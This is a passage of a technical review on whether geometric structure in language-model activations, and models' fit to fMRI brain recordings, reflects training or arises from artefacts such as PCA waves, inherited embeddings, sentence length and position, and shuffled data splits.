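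Park and colleagues also ran a simpler experiment that doesn't rely on angles. They estimated each category's vector from 70% of its words and projected the other 30% onto it, on a scale where members of the category should score 1 and other words 0. The held-out members scored close to 1 with the real vectors and close to 0 after shuffling. An untrained matrix should behave like the shuffled one, because its rows have no relation to meaning. Spelling may explain some of the result, though, because the word lists include plurals and capitalised forms, so "Dogs" could be held out when "dog" was used to estimate the vector.

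*The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the critique, also objected that joy words looked uncorrelated with sadness, although opposites should point in opposite directions. Park answered that the plot did not use an estimated joy vector, and found a cosine of 0.22 between joy and sadness. In Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions, that is ten times the typical value for random directions. Words for joy and sadness occur in many of the same sentences, which makes the positive sign less surprising.

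Park and colleagues also represent a set of categories as a polytope, a shape with one corner for each category. The shape alone is not evidence of training, because any three vectors form a triangle unless they lie on a line. Golechha and colleagues also got such shapes from their meaningless categories. Park replied that the theory makes the stronger prediction that the words gather at the corners, but acknowledged that in practice they are slightly dispersed.

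### Why ordered data give curves

Smooth arcs and loops under PCA can also appear without any learning. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, analysed a path in which each point is the previous point plus a random step. In a space with many more dimensions than steps, the steps are nearly perpendicular to each other, so the similarity between two points depends almost entirely on when the path reached them. For a path of $n$ steps, the position along the $k$-th principal component at time $t$ is proportional to

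$$\cos\left(\frac{\pi k t}{n}\right)$$

and this component holds a share $6/(\pi^2 k^2)$ of the variance, which is 61% for the first component and 15% for the second.

If we write $c$ for the first cosine, the second is $2c^2 - 1$, so plotting one component against the other gives a parabola, which seems to have a beginning, a turning point and an end. Other pairs of components give loops. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated a 1,000-step random walk in 10,000 dimensions and found an excellent match with these curves. They were studying the path of a network's weights during training, but the argument applies to any ordered vectors where each depends on earlier ones. *The purposeful drunkard* calls a random walk the null hypothesis for all such data.

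PCA can also produce waves from data that aren't a random walk. If the similarity between two positions in a long sequence depends only on how far apart they are, the principal components are close to sine and cosine waves, because the table of similarities is constant along its diagonals. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) uses Shinn's term "phantom oscillations" for waves that PCA finds in data without any. They can come from noise, from smoothness over time or space, or from small shifts between observations. Typically each component has its own frequency, and the slower waves explain more variance. In *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, a commentary on Shinn's work, Dyer and Kording (2023) point out that methods such as PCA optimise particular statistics of the data, which need not match the most intuitive explanation.

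The curve's prominence depends on how strongly each point is correlated with earlier ones. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also studied paths that are pulled back towards a centre at every step. With a stronger pull, the influence of earlier positions fades faster and the variance spreads more evenly over the principal components. If the points are independent, PCA finds no curve.

### Position curves before and after training

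The average of earlier tokens that causal attention computes in an untrained transformer can produce such a curve. If no words repeat, we can write the cosine between the averages at positions $m$ and $m'$, which is $\sqrt{m/m'}$ for $m < m'$, as

$$\exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\,|\ln m - \ln m'|\right)$$

so the similarity depends only on the distance between the two positions on a logarithmic scale. If we rescale the averages to equal length and sample positions evenly on that scale, PCA should therefore give wave-like components. A plot of one document's activations could show a neat arc from the start of the text to its end in a network that has learned nothing.

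Averaging over many documents shrinks the noise but keeps its correlations between positions, so the noise can still form an arc, which a plotting program will enlarge to fill the page. A better check is to split the documents into two halves and compute the average for each position in each half. A real position effect points the same way in both halves, while arcs that come from noise lie in unrelated directions.

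Before training, GPT-2's position vectors are independent random vectors, so neighbouring positions are no more alike than distant ones. With 1,024 positions in 768 dimensions, the first principal component then holds only about 0.5% of the variance. The smooth position curves that Song and Zhong found in trained GPT-2 therefore depend on training, which made neighbouring positions similar. PCA produces waves from vectors with this kind of similarity, so the particular arcs and spirals in the plot are not a separate finding. In transformers that encode position with fixed sine and cosine waves, the smoothness comes from the design instead.

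The order of the components can help distinguish a learned pattern from a phantom one. *From Neurons to Neutrons* applies PCA to the embeddings of proton numbers in a network trained on nuclear physics. The first two components separate even numbers from odd ones. Smoothness alone would put slow waves first. Alternation between even and odd is the fastest possible wave, so smoothness cannot explain why it appears in the first two components.

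### Two senses of "from the data"

Geometry can come from the data in two ways. First, similarities in the input can pass through whatever weights the network has. Two reports about the same football match use many of the same words, so even a random network gives them similar average activations. Second, the network can learn the statistics of the text during training. "Monday" and "Tuesday" have nothing in common as input tokens, but they occur in similar sentences, so training gives them similar embeddings. Randomising the embedding table removes only this second, learned kind of geometry.

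The days of the week illustrate the second kind. In an untrained table, their seven embeddings are unrelated, so any two principal components account for about a third of the variance and the days appear in no particular order. If training gives neighbouring days a cosine similarity of 0.5, days two apart 0.2 and days three apart 0.1, counting Sunday and Monday as neighbours, the first two components account for 62% of the variance and arrange the days in order around a circle. The similarities come from training, and PCA turns them into a circle. Testing whether the model uses the circle to calculate dates requires an intervention.

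Such clear shapes may also be rare. A commenter on *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* reports looking at about 2,000 clusters from sparse autoencoders on Mistral-7B. Only the weekdays and the months seemed clearly interesting, though the commenter adds that the search method or the autoencoders may have been too limited to find others.

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, explain how next-token prediction can produce parallel directions. Let $f(x)$ be the final activation for a context $x$ and $g$ a token's unembedding vector. The model's probabilities then satisfy

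$$\ln \frac{p(\text{queen} \mid x)}{p(\text{king} \mid x)} = f(x) \cdot \big(g(\text{queen}) - g(\text{king})\big)$$

Suppose that in every context that does not specify gender, "queen" is as likely relative to "king" as "woman" is relative to "man". Then $g(\text{queen}) - g(\text{king})$ and $g(\text{woman}) - g(\text{man})$ have the same inner product with the $f(x)$ of every such context, so their projections onto the span of these $f(x)$ are equal.

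Real text rarely meets that condition exactly, and Jiang and colleagues call it restrictive. Their second argument concerns contexts that do determine the concept, where the model has to push the probability of the wrong word towards zero, so the inner product must keep growing. For a simplified version of this problem with fixed context vectors, they prove that gradient descent turns the differences for all such word pairs towards a single direction. They conclude that linear structure does not depend on the architecture.

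In an untrained embedding table, the differences "king" minus "queen" and "man" minus "woman" are unrelated, with a cosine of about $\pm 1/\sqrt{d}$, so clearly parallel differences are evidence of training. This holds only if the pairs share no word. Even in a random table, "dog" minus "tax" and "dog" minus "bridge" have a cosine of about 0.5, because both contain the vector for "dog".

*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) tests how text statistics affect a model's geometry. The distance between two contexts is measured by how much the model's next-token probabilities differ between them. Picozzi trained transformers and two types of recurrent network on eight pairs of artificial languages. The languages in each pair had the same token frequencies and were equally predictable, but differed in which tokens tended to follow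 which. Changing the language reproduced over 99% of the intended (squared) difference in geometry, while changing the architecture had almost no effect.

This is strong evidence that the statistics of the training text, beyond token frequency, determine the geometry of a model's outputs. To some extent this must be true, because two models that predict the same language accurately must give similar probabilities. Activations are less constrained: across ten language models, the rank correlation between models averaged 0.88 for output distances and 0.62 for distances between middle-layer activations. One reason, as Picozzi explains, is that an invertible linear change to the activations leaves a model's behaviour the same if later weights undo it. Such a change can turn a right angle between two activation directions into almost any other angle, so the training text cannot determine activation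 angles through the model's predictions alone.

### Clusters inherited from the embedding table

Once training has grouped related words in the embedding table, the residual stream carries the groups into every later layer. Suppose that "dog" and "puppy" have embeddings with a cosine of 0.6, that the embedding makes up 30% of each activation's squared length, and that the rest is unrelated. The two activations then have a cosine of 0.18, which is over 11 times the typical value for random directions in 4,096 dimensions. A clustering algorithm could easily group them, even though no layer has computed a relation between them. Similarly, much of the information in the probe for latitude and longitude came from the embeddings of place names.

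A cluster plot from a late layer therefore needs a comparison with the same plot for the embeddings, or for a network with trained embeddings and random layers. To study what the context contributes, one can also subtract each token's average activation.

*The Signs Were Always There* gives an example in which a random network does differ from a trained one. The method runs each vocabulary token through the model on its own and records only whether each dimension of the activation is positive or negative. It then tests how well a dimension's sign separates a category, such as animals or metals, from the rest of the vocabulary:

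$$\text{score} = \frac{1 + |p_{\text{in}} - p_{\text{out}}|}{2}$$

where $p_{\text{in}}$ is the share of the category's words for which the dimension is positive, and $p_{\text{out}}$ is the same share for other tokens. The paper compares trained models with one randomly initialised copy of each.

| Model | Trained | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 0.801 | 0.608 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.763 | 0.603 |
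| Mistral 7B | 0.844 | 0.679 |

The random scores look clearly above chance next to 0.5, but 0.5 is the wrong comparison if the method keeps the best dimension for each category, as it does in the paper's main results. With 50 words per category, the best of 2,560 dimensions with random signs would typically score about 0.63. For random sets of 50 words in the trained models, the 95th percentile of the best score was between 0.63 and 0.65. By that standard, the random copies of Qwen and Gemma did no better than chance. (The trained models score higher in the main results than in this comparison, at 0.85 to 0.88, so the two calculations may not be identical.)

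The random copy of Mistral still scores higher than expected. The paper attributes the remaining effect in random models to similarity between input embeddings, and suggests that it is stronger in Mistral because its vocabulary is smaller. But different words in a random embedding table are not systematically similar. A smaller vocabulary could also raise the score by leaving fewer single-token words in each category. With 28 words instead of 50, the best of Mistral's 4,096 dimensions would score about 0.68 by chance.

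A coarser pattern in the same models did not depend on training. Plotting the values of all dimensions across the layers gave a lattice that widened with depth and looked the same for twenty different prompts. It also appeared in randomly initialised language, vision and audio models. We would expect the widening because the length of the residual stream grows as each layer adds its output. Training did change the pattern inside the lattice, making its density uneven.

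The word categories depend on training, but mostly through the embedding table. In Gemma and Qwen 3.5-4B, each of the 175 categories had at least one embedding dimension that reached the paper's threshold of 0.75 before any layer had processed the embeddings. In the larger Qwen3-32B, 170 categories reached the threshold in the embeddings, and all 175 did at layer 48. The method runs each token on its own, so the layers could not add information from context.

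Ambiguous words in sentences are a better test of the later layers, because the embedding table gives "train" the same vector whether it means a vehicle or teaching someone. In the four trained models, the features for categories such as vehicles scored a word higher in the matching sense in 69% to 83% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. This doesn't establish that the trained layers resolve the ambiguity. Words such as "station" and "passengers" tend to appear near "train" when it means the vehicle, and even random attention would mix their trained embeddings into the activation. The comparison therefore has to keep the trained table and randomise only the layers, since randomising the whole model, as the paper does for its category scores, would remove those embeddings too.

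## Model and brain comparisons explained by length and position

Neuroscientists compare a language model's activations with brain recordings of people reading or hearing the same text. Untrained networks also do surprisingly well in these comparisons, and researchers have traced most of this success to two simple properties of the text, sentence length and position.

### What a brain score measures

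*The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues, 2021), the best-known comparison, tested 43 language models on three sets of brain recordings. It gave most weight to the Pereira data, recorded with fMRI while people read short passages one sentence at a time. fMRI measures changes in blood oxygen, and the data have one number per sentence for each voxel, a small cube of brain tissue.

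The researchers ran the same sentences through each model and fitted a linear regression that predicts each voxel's response from the activations. They then correlated the predictions $\hat y$ with the real responses $y$ to sentences that the regression had not seen:

$$\text{brain score} = \frac{r(\hat y, y)}{\text{ceiling}}$$

The ceiling is an estimate of the highest correlation that the noise in the recordings allows. It was 0.32 for the Pereira data, so a correlation of 0.16 gives a brain score of 50%. A brain score is much like the score of a linear probe whose labels are brain responses.

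GPT2-XL, a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, scored close to 100% on two of the three datasets. Models with random weights also scored well above chance, and those that did well before training tended to do well after it. Schrimpf and colleagues took this as a sign that architecture contributes a lot to a model's fit to the brain. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) went further in *Brain-Like Language Processing via a Shallow Untrained Multihead Attention Network*, proposing that the brain's language system may resemble an untrained encoder that feeds a trained decoder.

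These conclusions follow only if a model must process language somewhat as the brain does to predict the responses. But a model might instead predict them from sentence length. A voxel might respond more strongly to long sentences, because they give the reader more to do in the same four seconds, and a random network's activations carry information about length.

### Two simple features in place of the random network

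Feghhi and colleagues tested this on both experiments in the Pereira data. Nine people read 384 sentences in 96 passages in one experiment, and six people read 243 sentences in 72 passages in the other. The researchers described each sentence by its number of words and its position in the passage, from first to fourth. They also summed each sentence's token activations in GPT2-XL with random weights, using ten random seeds and the best layer for each seed.

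The activations of an untrained GPT-2 encode sentence length because GELU's output has a positive mean, and they encode a sentence's position within a passage because sentences at the same place in different passages share many position vectors.

The researchers fitted regressions on all seven combinations of length, position and activations. They gave each set of features its own penalty, because a single penalty can keep a regression from making proper use of a few simple features alongside 1,600 activation dimensions. They held out whole passages and measured $R^2$ on the responses to them.

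Length and position together had a higher average $R^2$ than any other combination, including the one that added the activations. Extra features can lower the score on new data because they give the regression more noise to fit. To allow for this, the researchers also picked the best combination for each voxel separately, then calculated how much of what the model explains the simple features explain too:

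$$\Omega = 1 - \frac{R^2_{\text{simple + model}} - R^2_{\text{simple}}}{R^2_{\text{model}}}$$

If the model alone explains 2% of the variance, the simple features 2.5% and both together 2.6%, then $\Omega$ is 95%. For the untrained GPT2-XL, $\Omega$ was 98.4% in the experiment with 384 sentences and 100% in the one with 243. Adding the activations significantly improved the predictions for about 1% of voxels in each experiment, which can easily happen by chance in a test at the 5% level. No voxels showed a significant improvement after correction for multiple tests.

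The choice of layers also counts against the idea that the architecture is brain-like. In the larger experiment, where position mattered most, the embedding layer, which comes before any attention or MLP, was best for six of the ten seeds. In the smaller experiment, where length mattered more, the first or second layer was best for nine of the ten, which fits with length becoming easier to read after the first MLP.

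*Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to all three of the original datasets. Position and word rate, the number of words per recording, accounted for over 98% of what the untrained GPT2-XL explained in each dataset.

The result also depends on what counts as untrained. *Artificial Neural Network Language Models Predict Human Brain Responses to Language* (2024) reports that drawing all of a model's weights from a normal distribution reduces its score to about zero. GPT-2's usual initialisation differs because it sets the scaling factors in the normalisation layers to 1.

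### How shuffled sentences inflate the scores

Holding out whole passages turned out to be important. Schrimpf and colleagues, like several later groups that used these data, had assigned individual sentences to the training and test sets at random, so a test sentence often had neighbours from its own passage in the training set. Brain responses close together in time resemble each other, partly for reasons unrelated to the text, so a regression can predict them well just from features that identify the passage.

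To measure this effect, Feghhi and colleagues built a model that doesn't use the text. It gives each sentence a vector with a 1 in its own position and zeros elsewhere, then smooths the values within each passage. This makes vectors from the same passage similar and vectors from different passages perpendicular.

On shuffled sentences, this model outperformed the trained GPT2-XL in both Pereira experiments. It accounted for 81.5% of what GPT2-XL explained in the larger experiment and 62.7% in the smaller one. On held-out passages it scores zero by construction. The choice of split also reversed the ranking of GPT2-XL's layers: across layers, the scores from the two methods had correlations of −0.93 and −0.76. (Some of the blurred model's success may still be due to language, as Hadidi and colleagues point out, because sentences from one passage also have similar content.)

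An untrained attention layer is much like the blurred model. It roughly averages the tokens so far, so if every sentence has 13 words and no word repeats, its outputs at the ends of a passage's third and fourth sentences have a cosine similarity of about 0.87. Averages from different passages share little except common words.

This may explain the high scores of SUMA, the untrained network that AlKhamissi and colleagues built by applying one normalisation step and one attention layer twice. They read its activations at the last token and credit its scores mainly to attention and the tokenizer. The last token's own vector scored close to zero, as expected for the Pereira data, where that token is always a full stop. A plain average of the tokens scored nearly as well as attention. Hadidi and colleagues list the work among studies that used shuffled splits.

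The table compares SUMA with six trained GPT-2 and LLaMA-2 models.

| Recordings | Text | SUMA, untrained | Trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira | Short passages | 0.43 | 0.32–0.41 |
| Blank | Stories | 0.44 | 0.01–0.10 |
| Fedorenko | Sentences, word by word | 0.34 | 0.22–0.30 |
| Wehbe | A chapter of a novel | 0.21 | 0.02–0.11 |
| Tuckute | Separate sentences | 0.19 | 0.29–0.37 |

SUMA beats every trained model on the four datasets in which neighbouring recordings belong to the same sentence, passage or story. On the Tuckute data, where each recording is for a separate sentence, it does worse than all of them. Shuffled splits would produce this pattern, but only a rerun with whole passages and stories held out could confirm that they caused it.

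AlKhamissi and colleagues found that sentence length and position predicted much less of the variance in the Pereira data than their models did. This doesn't necessarily contradict Feghhi and colleagues, because length and position don't identify the passage a sentence comes from. They would therefore miss most of the variance that a model can predict under a shuffled split by identifying the passage.

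### What remained for the trained model

With whole passages held out, the trained GPT2-XL explained 3.2% of the variance in the larger Pereira experiment and 3.7% in the smaller one. Feghhi and colleagues tested how much of this explained variance simpler features could account for. They started with length and position, then added static word embeddings, which give each content word the same vector in every context. They next added vectors for word senses, which distinguish the computer mouse from the animal, and finally vectors for sentence structure. The table gives $\Omega$ in percent.

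| Features so far | 384 sentences | 243 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Length and position | 39.1 | 60.7 |
| Adding static word embeddings | 81.2 | 90.1 |
| Adding word senses | 86.2 | 92.5 |
| Adding sentence structure | 89.9 | 97.8 |

After controlling for static word embeddings, 19% and 10% of what the model explained remained in the two experiments. Word senses and sentence structure account for about half of that remainder in the larger experiment and over three quarters in the smaller one. The sentence-structure vectors were averages of a language model's own activations over sentences with the same grammar, so using them describes what the model contributes rather than replacing the model with something simpler.

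Static word embeddings are also a product of training, so the 42 and 29 points they add in the table may reflect what the model learned about words, but they are not evidence that it used context. Length and position differ from embeddings because an untrained network also provides them.

Hadidi and colleagues got similar results for GPT2-XL and three other trained models. Models that use context still scored higher than static word embeddings on all three datasets, so context, or something that goes with it, does improve the predictions. The main finding of Schrimpf and colleagues was that models which predict the next word better also predict the brain better, but with whole passages and stories held out, there was no significant correlation between the two abilities among models that use context.

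Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, had questioned that finding on other grounds. Within a language model, the representations that best predicted future words predicted brain responses less well than others did. They argue that language models fit brain data because they capture many different features of language, not because brains and models share the goal of predicting words.

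### Random and code-trained models as references

Training contributed more in a larger study. *Neural Language Models are not Born Equal to Fit Brain Data* (Pasquiou, Lakretz and colleagues, 2022) used recordings of 51 people listening to *The Little Prince* and tested predictions on whole held-out stretches of about ten minutes. An untrained LSTM predicted the responses with an average correlation of 0.063. A table that gave each word a fixed random vector did equally well, but an untrained four-layer GPT-2 scored 0.016 lower, so the transformer architecture was a disadvantage before training.

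Pasquiou and colleagues suggest that the untrained models mostly capture the brain's similar responses each time a word such as "the" is repeated, and that mixing in context makes repeated words harder to recognise. Their method also adds up the vectors of words heard close together, so the regression could have recovered word rate as well. Training raised GPT-2's correlation by 0.045, roughly doubling it, and the LSTM's by 0.031.

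Parra's comparison of story-trained and random models had too few networks to produce a significant result. Parra also trained 20 models of the same design on computer code. All the models share a tokenizer, and each score is a correlation averaged over the layers.

| Recordings | Random weights | Trained on code | Trained on English stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira, 243 sentences | 0.064 | 0.069 | 0.122 |
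| Tuckute | 0.274 | 0.266 | 0.325 |
| Blank | 0.040 | 0.049 | 0.054 |
| Fedorenko | 0.175 | 0.170 | 0.170 |

On the Pereira and Tuckute data, the gap between the English and code models is significant after correction. Training changed the code models' weights too, so larger weights alone are unlikely to explain the gap. A code model scores 0.266 and the random models score 0.274, so the code model's score is not good evidence that programming languages and the brain share some abstract structure.

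It is less clear what the English models learned. Parra replaced each content word in the stories with an invented word, the same one every time. Models trained on this text never learned the usual content words, yet scored 0.115 on the Pereira sentences, compared with 0.107 for models trained on the original stories for the same length of time. Shuffling the word order and swapping words within each part of speech lowered the score only to 0.096. Small differences mean little with three models per condition, but most of the gain from training on English evidently does not depend on the meanings of the content words.

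*Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (Parra, 2025) reports that setting the position encodings of 19 trained language models to zero lowered brain scores by up to 0.4. The paper interprets this drop as a sign that information about sentence structure matters. We would also expect a drop if the scores depend partly on length and position, and a trained model may work badly for other reasons without its usual position encodings.

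The same paper reports that models trained on proteins show no alignment with the brain. These models are a weaker control than language models with random weights, because a model built for amino acid sequences probably can't represent English words properly and so may lose the input statistics that an untrained language model keeps.

### Alignment beyond single words

Merlin and Toneva's scrambled-word experiment avoids the problem of length and position because scrambling a passage doesn't change its number of words or positions. To also control for next-word prediction, they fine-tuned GPT-2 models on other parts of the book the participants read, and stopped training when scrambling hurt next-word prediction about as much as it did in the original models.

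In two language areas, the inferior frontal gyrus and the angular gyrus, scrambling still reduced the fit to the brain more for the fine-tuned models. Merlin and Toneva conclude that the match there depends on more than single words and next-word prediction, and suggest that information about combinations of words is responsible. They acknowledge that statistical significance is hard to reach with eight participants. Their subtraction also assumes that brain alignment rises linearly with prediction accuracy, and the two had a correlation of 0.61 in their data.

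A later paper, *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (Merlin and Toneva, 2026), trained models to predict brain activity badly while still predicting text well. Control models had the same training but with the brain images in random order. The altered models did worse overall on more than 200 language tests, although for GPT-2 the effect was not significant on one set of recordings and inconsistent on the other. Doing well on the tests and predicting brain activity therefore seem to depend on some of the same information in the activations. Some of that information could be as simple as word identity, which many of the tests require.

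### How far the result depends on the recordings

The nearly complete explanation of the untrained model's score comes from three small datasets. In the Fedorenko data, five people with electrodes on the surface of the brain read 52 eight-word sentences. A word's position in the sentence accounted for everything the untrained GPT2-XL explained and about 82% of what the trained one explained. On the Blank data, with whole stories held out, even the trained GPT2-XL did no better than chance, so there was hardly any predictive success to explain.

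Hadidi and colleagues limit their conclusions to these datasets. They reviewed 28 studies that used other recordings and found only one with shuffled splits. Studies with longer, more natural stories and more data per person often find that models that predict the next word better also fit brain recordings better. Noise and small samples also hurt a model with thousands of dimensions more than they hurt a handful of simple features, so the results may understate how much the trained model could explain.

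The position signal in the brain may come from language processing. In many electrodes in the Fedorenko data, activity rises from word to word as the reader builds up the meaning of the sentence. A random network can predict that rise from its position vectors alone, without building any meaning.
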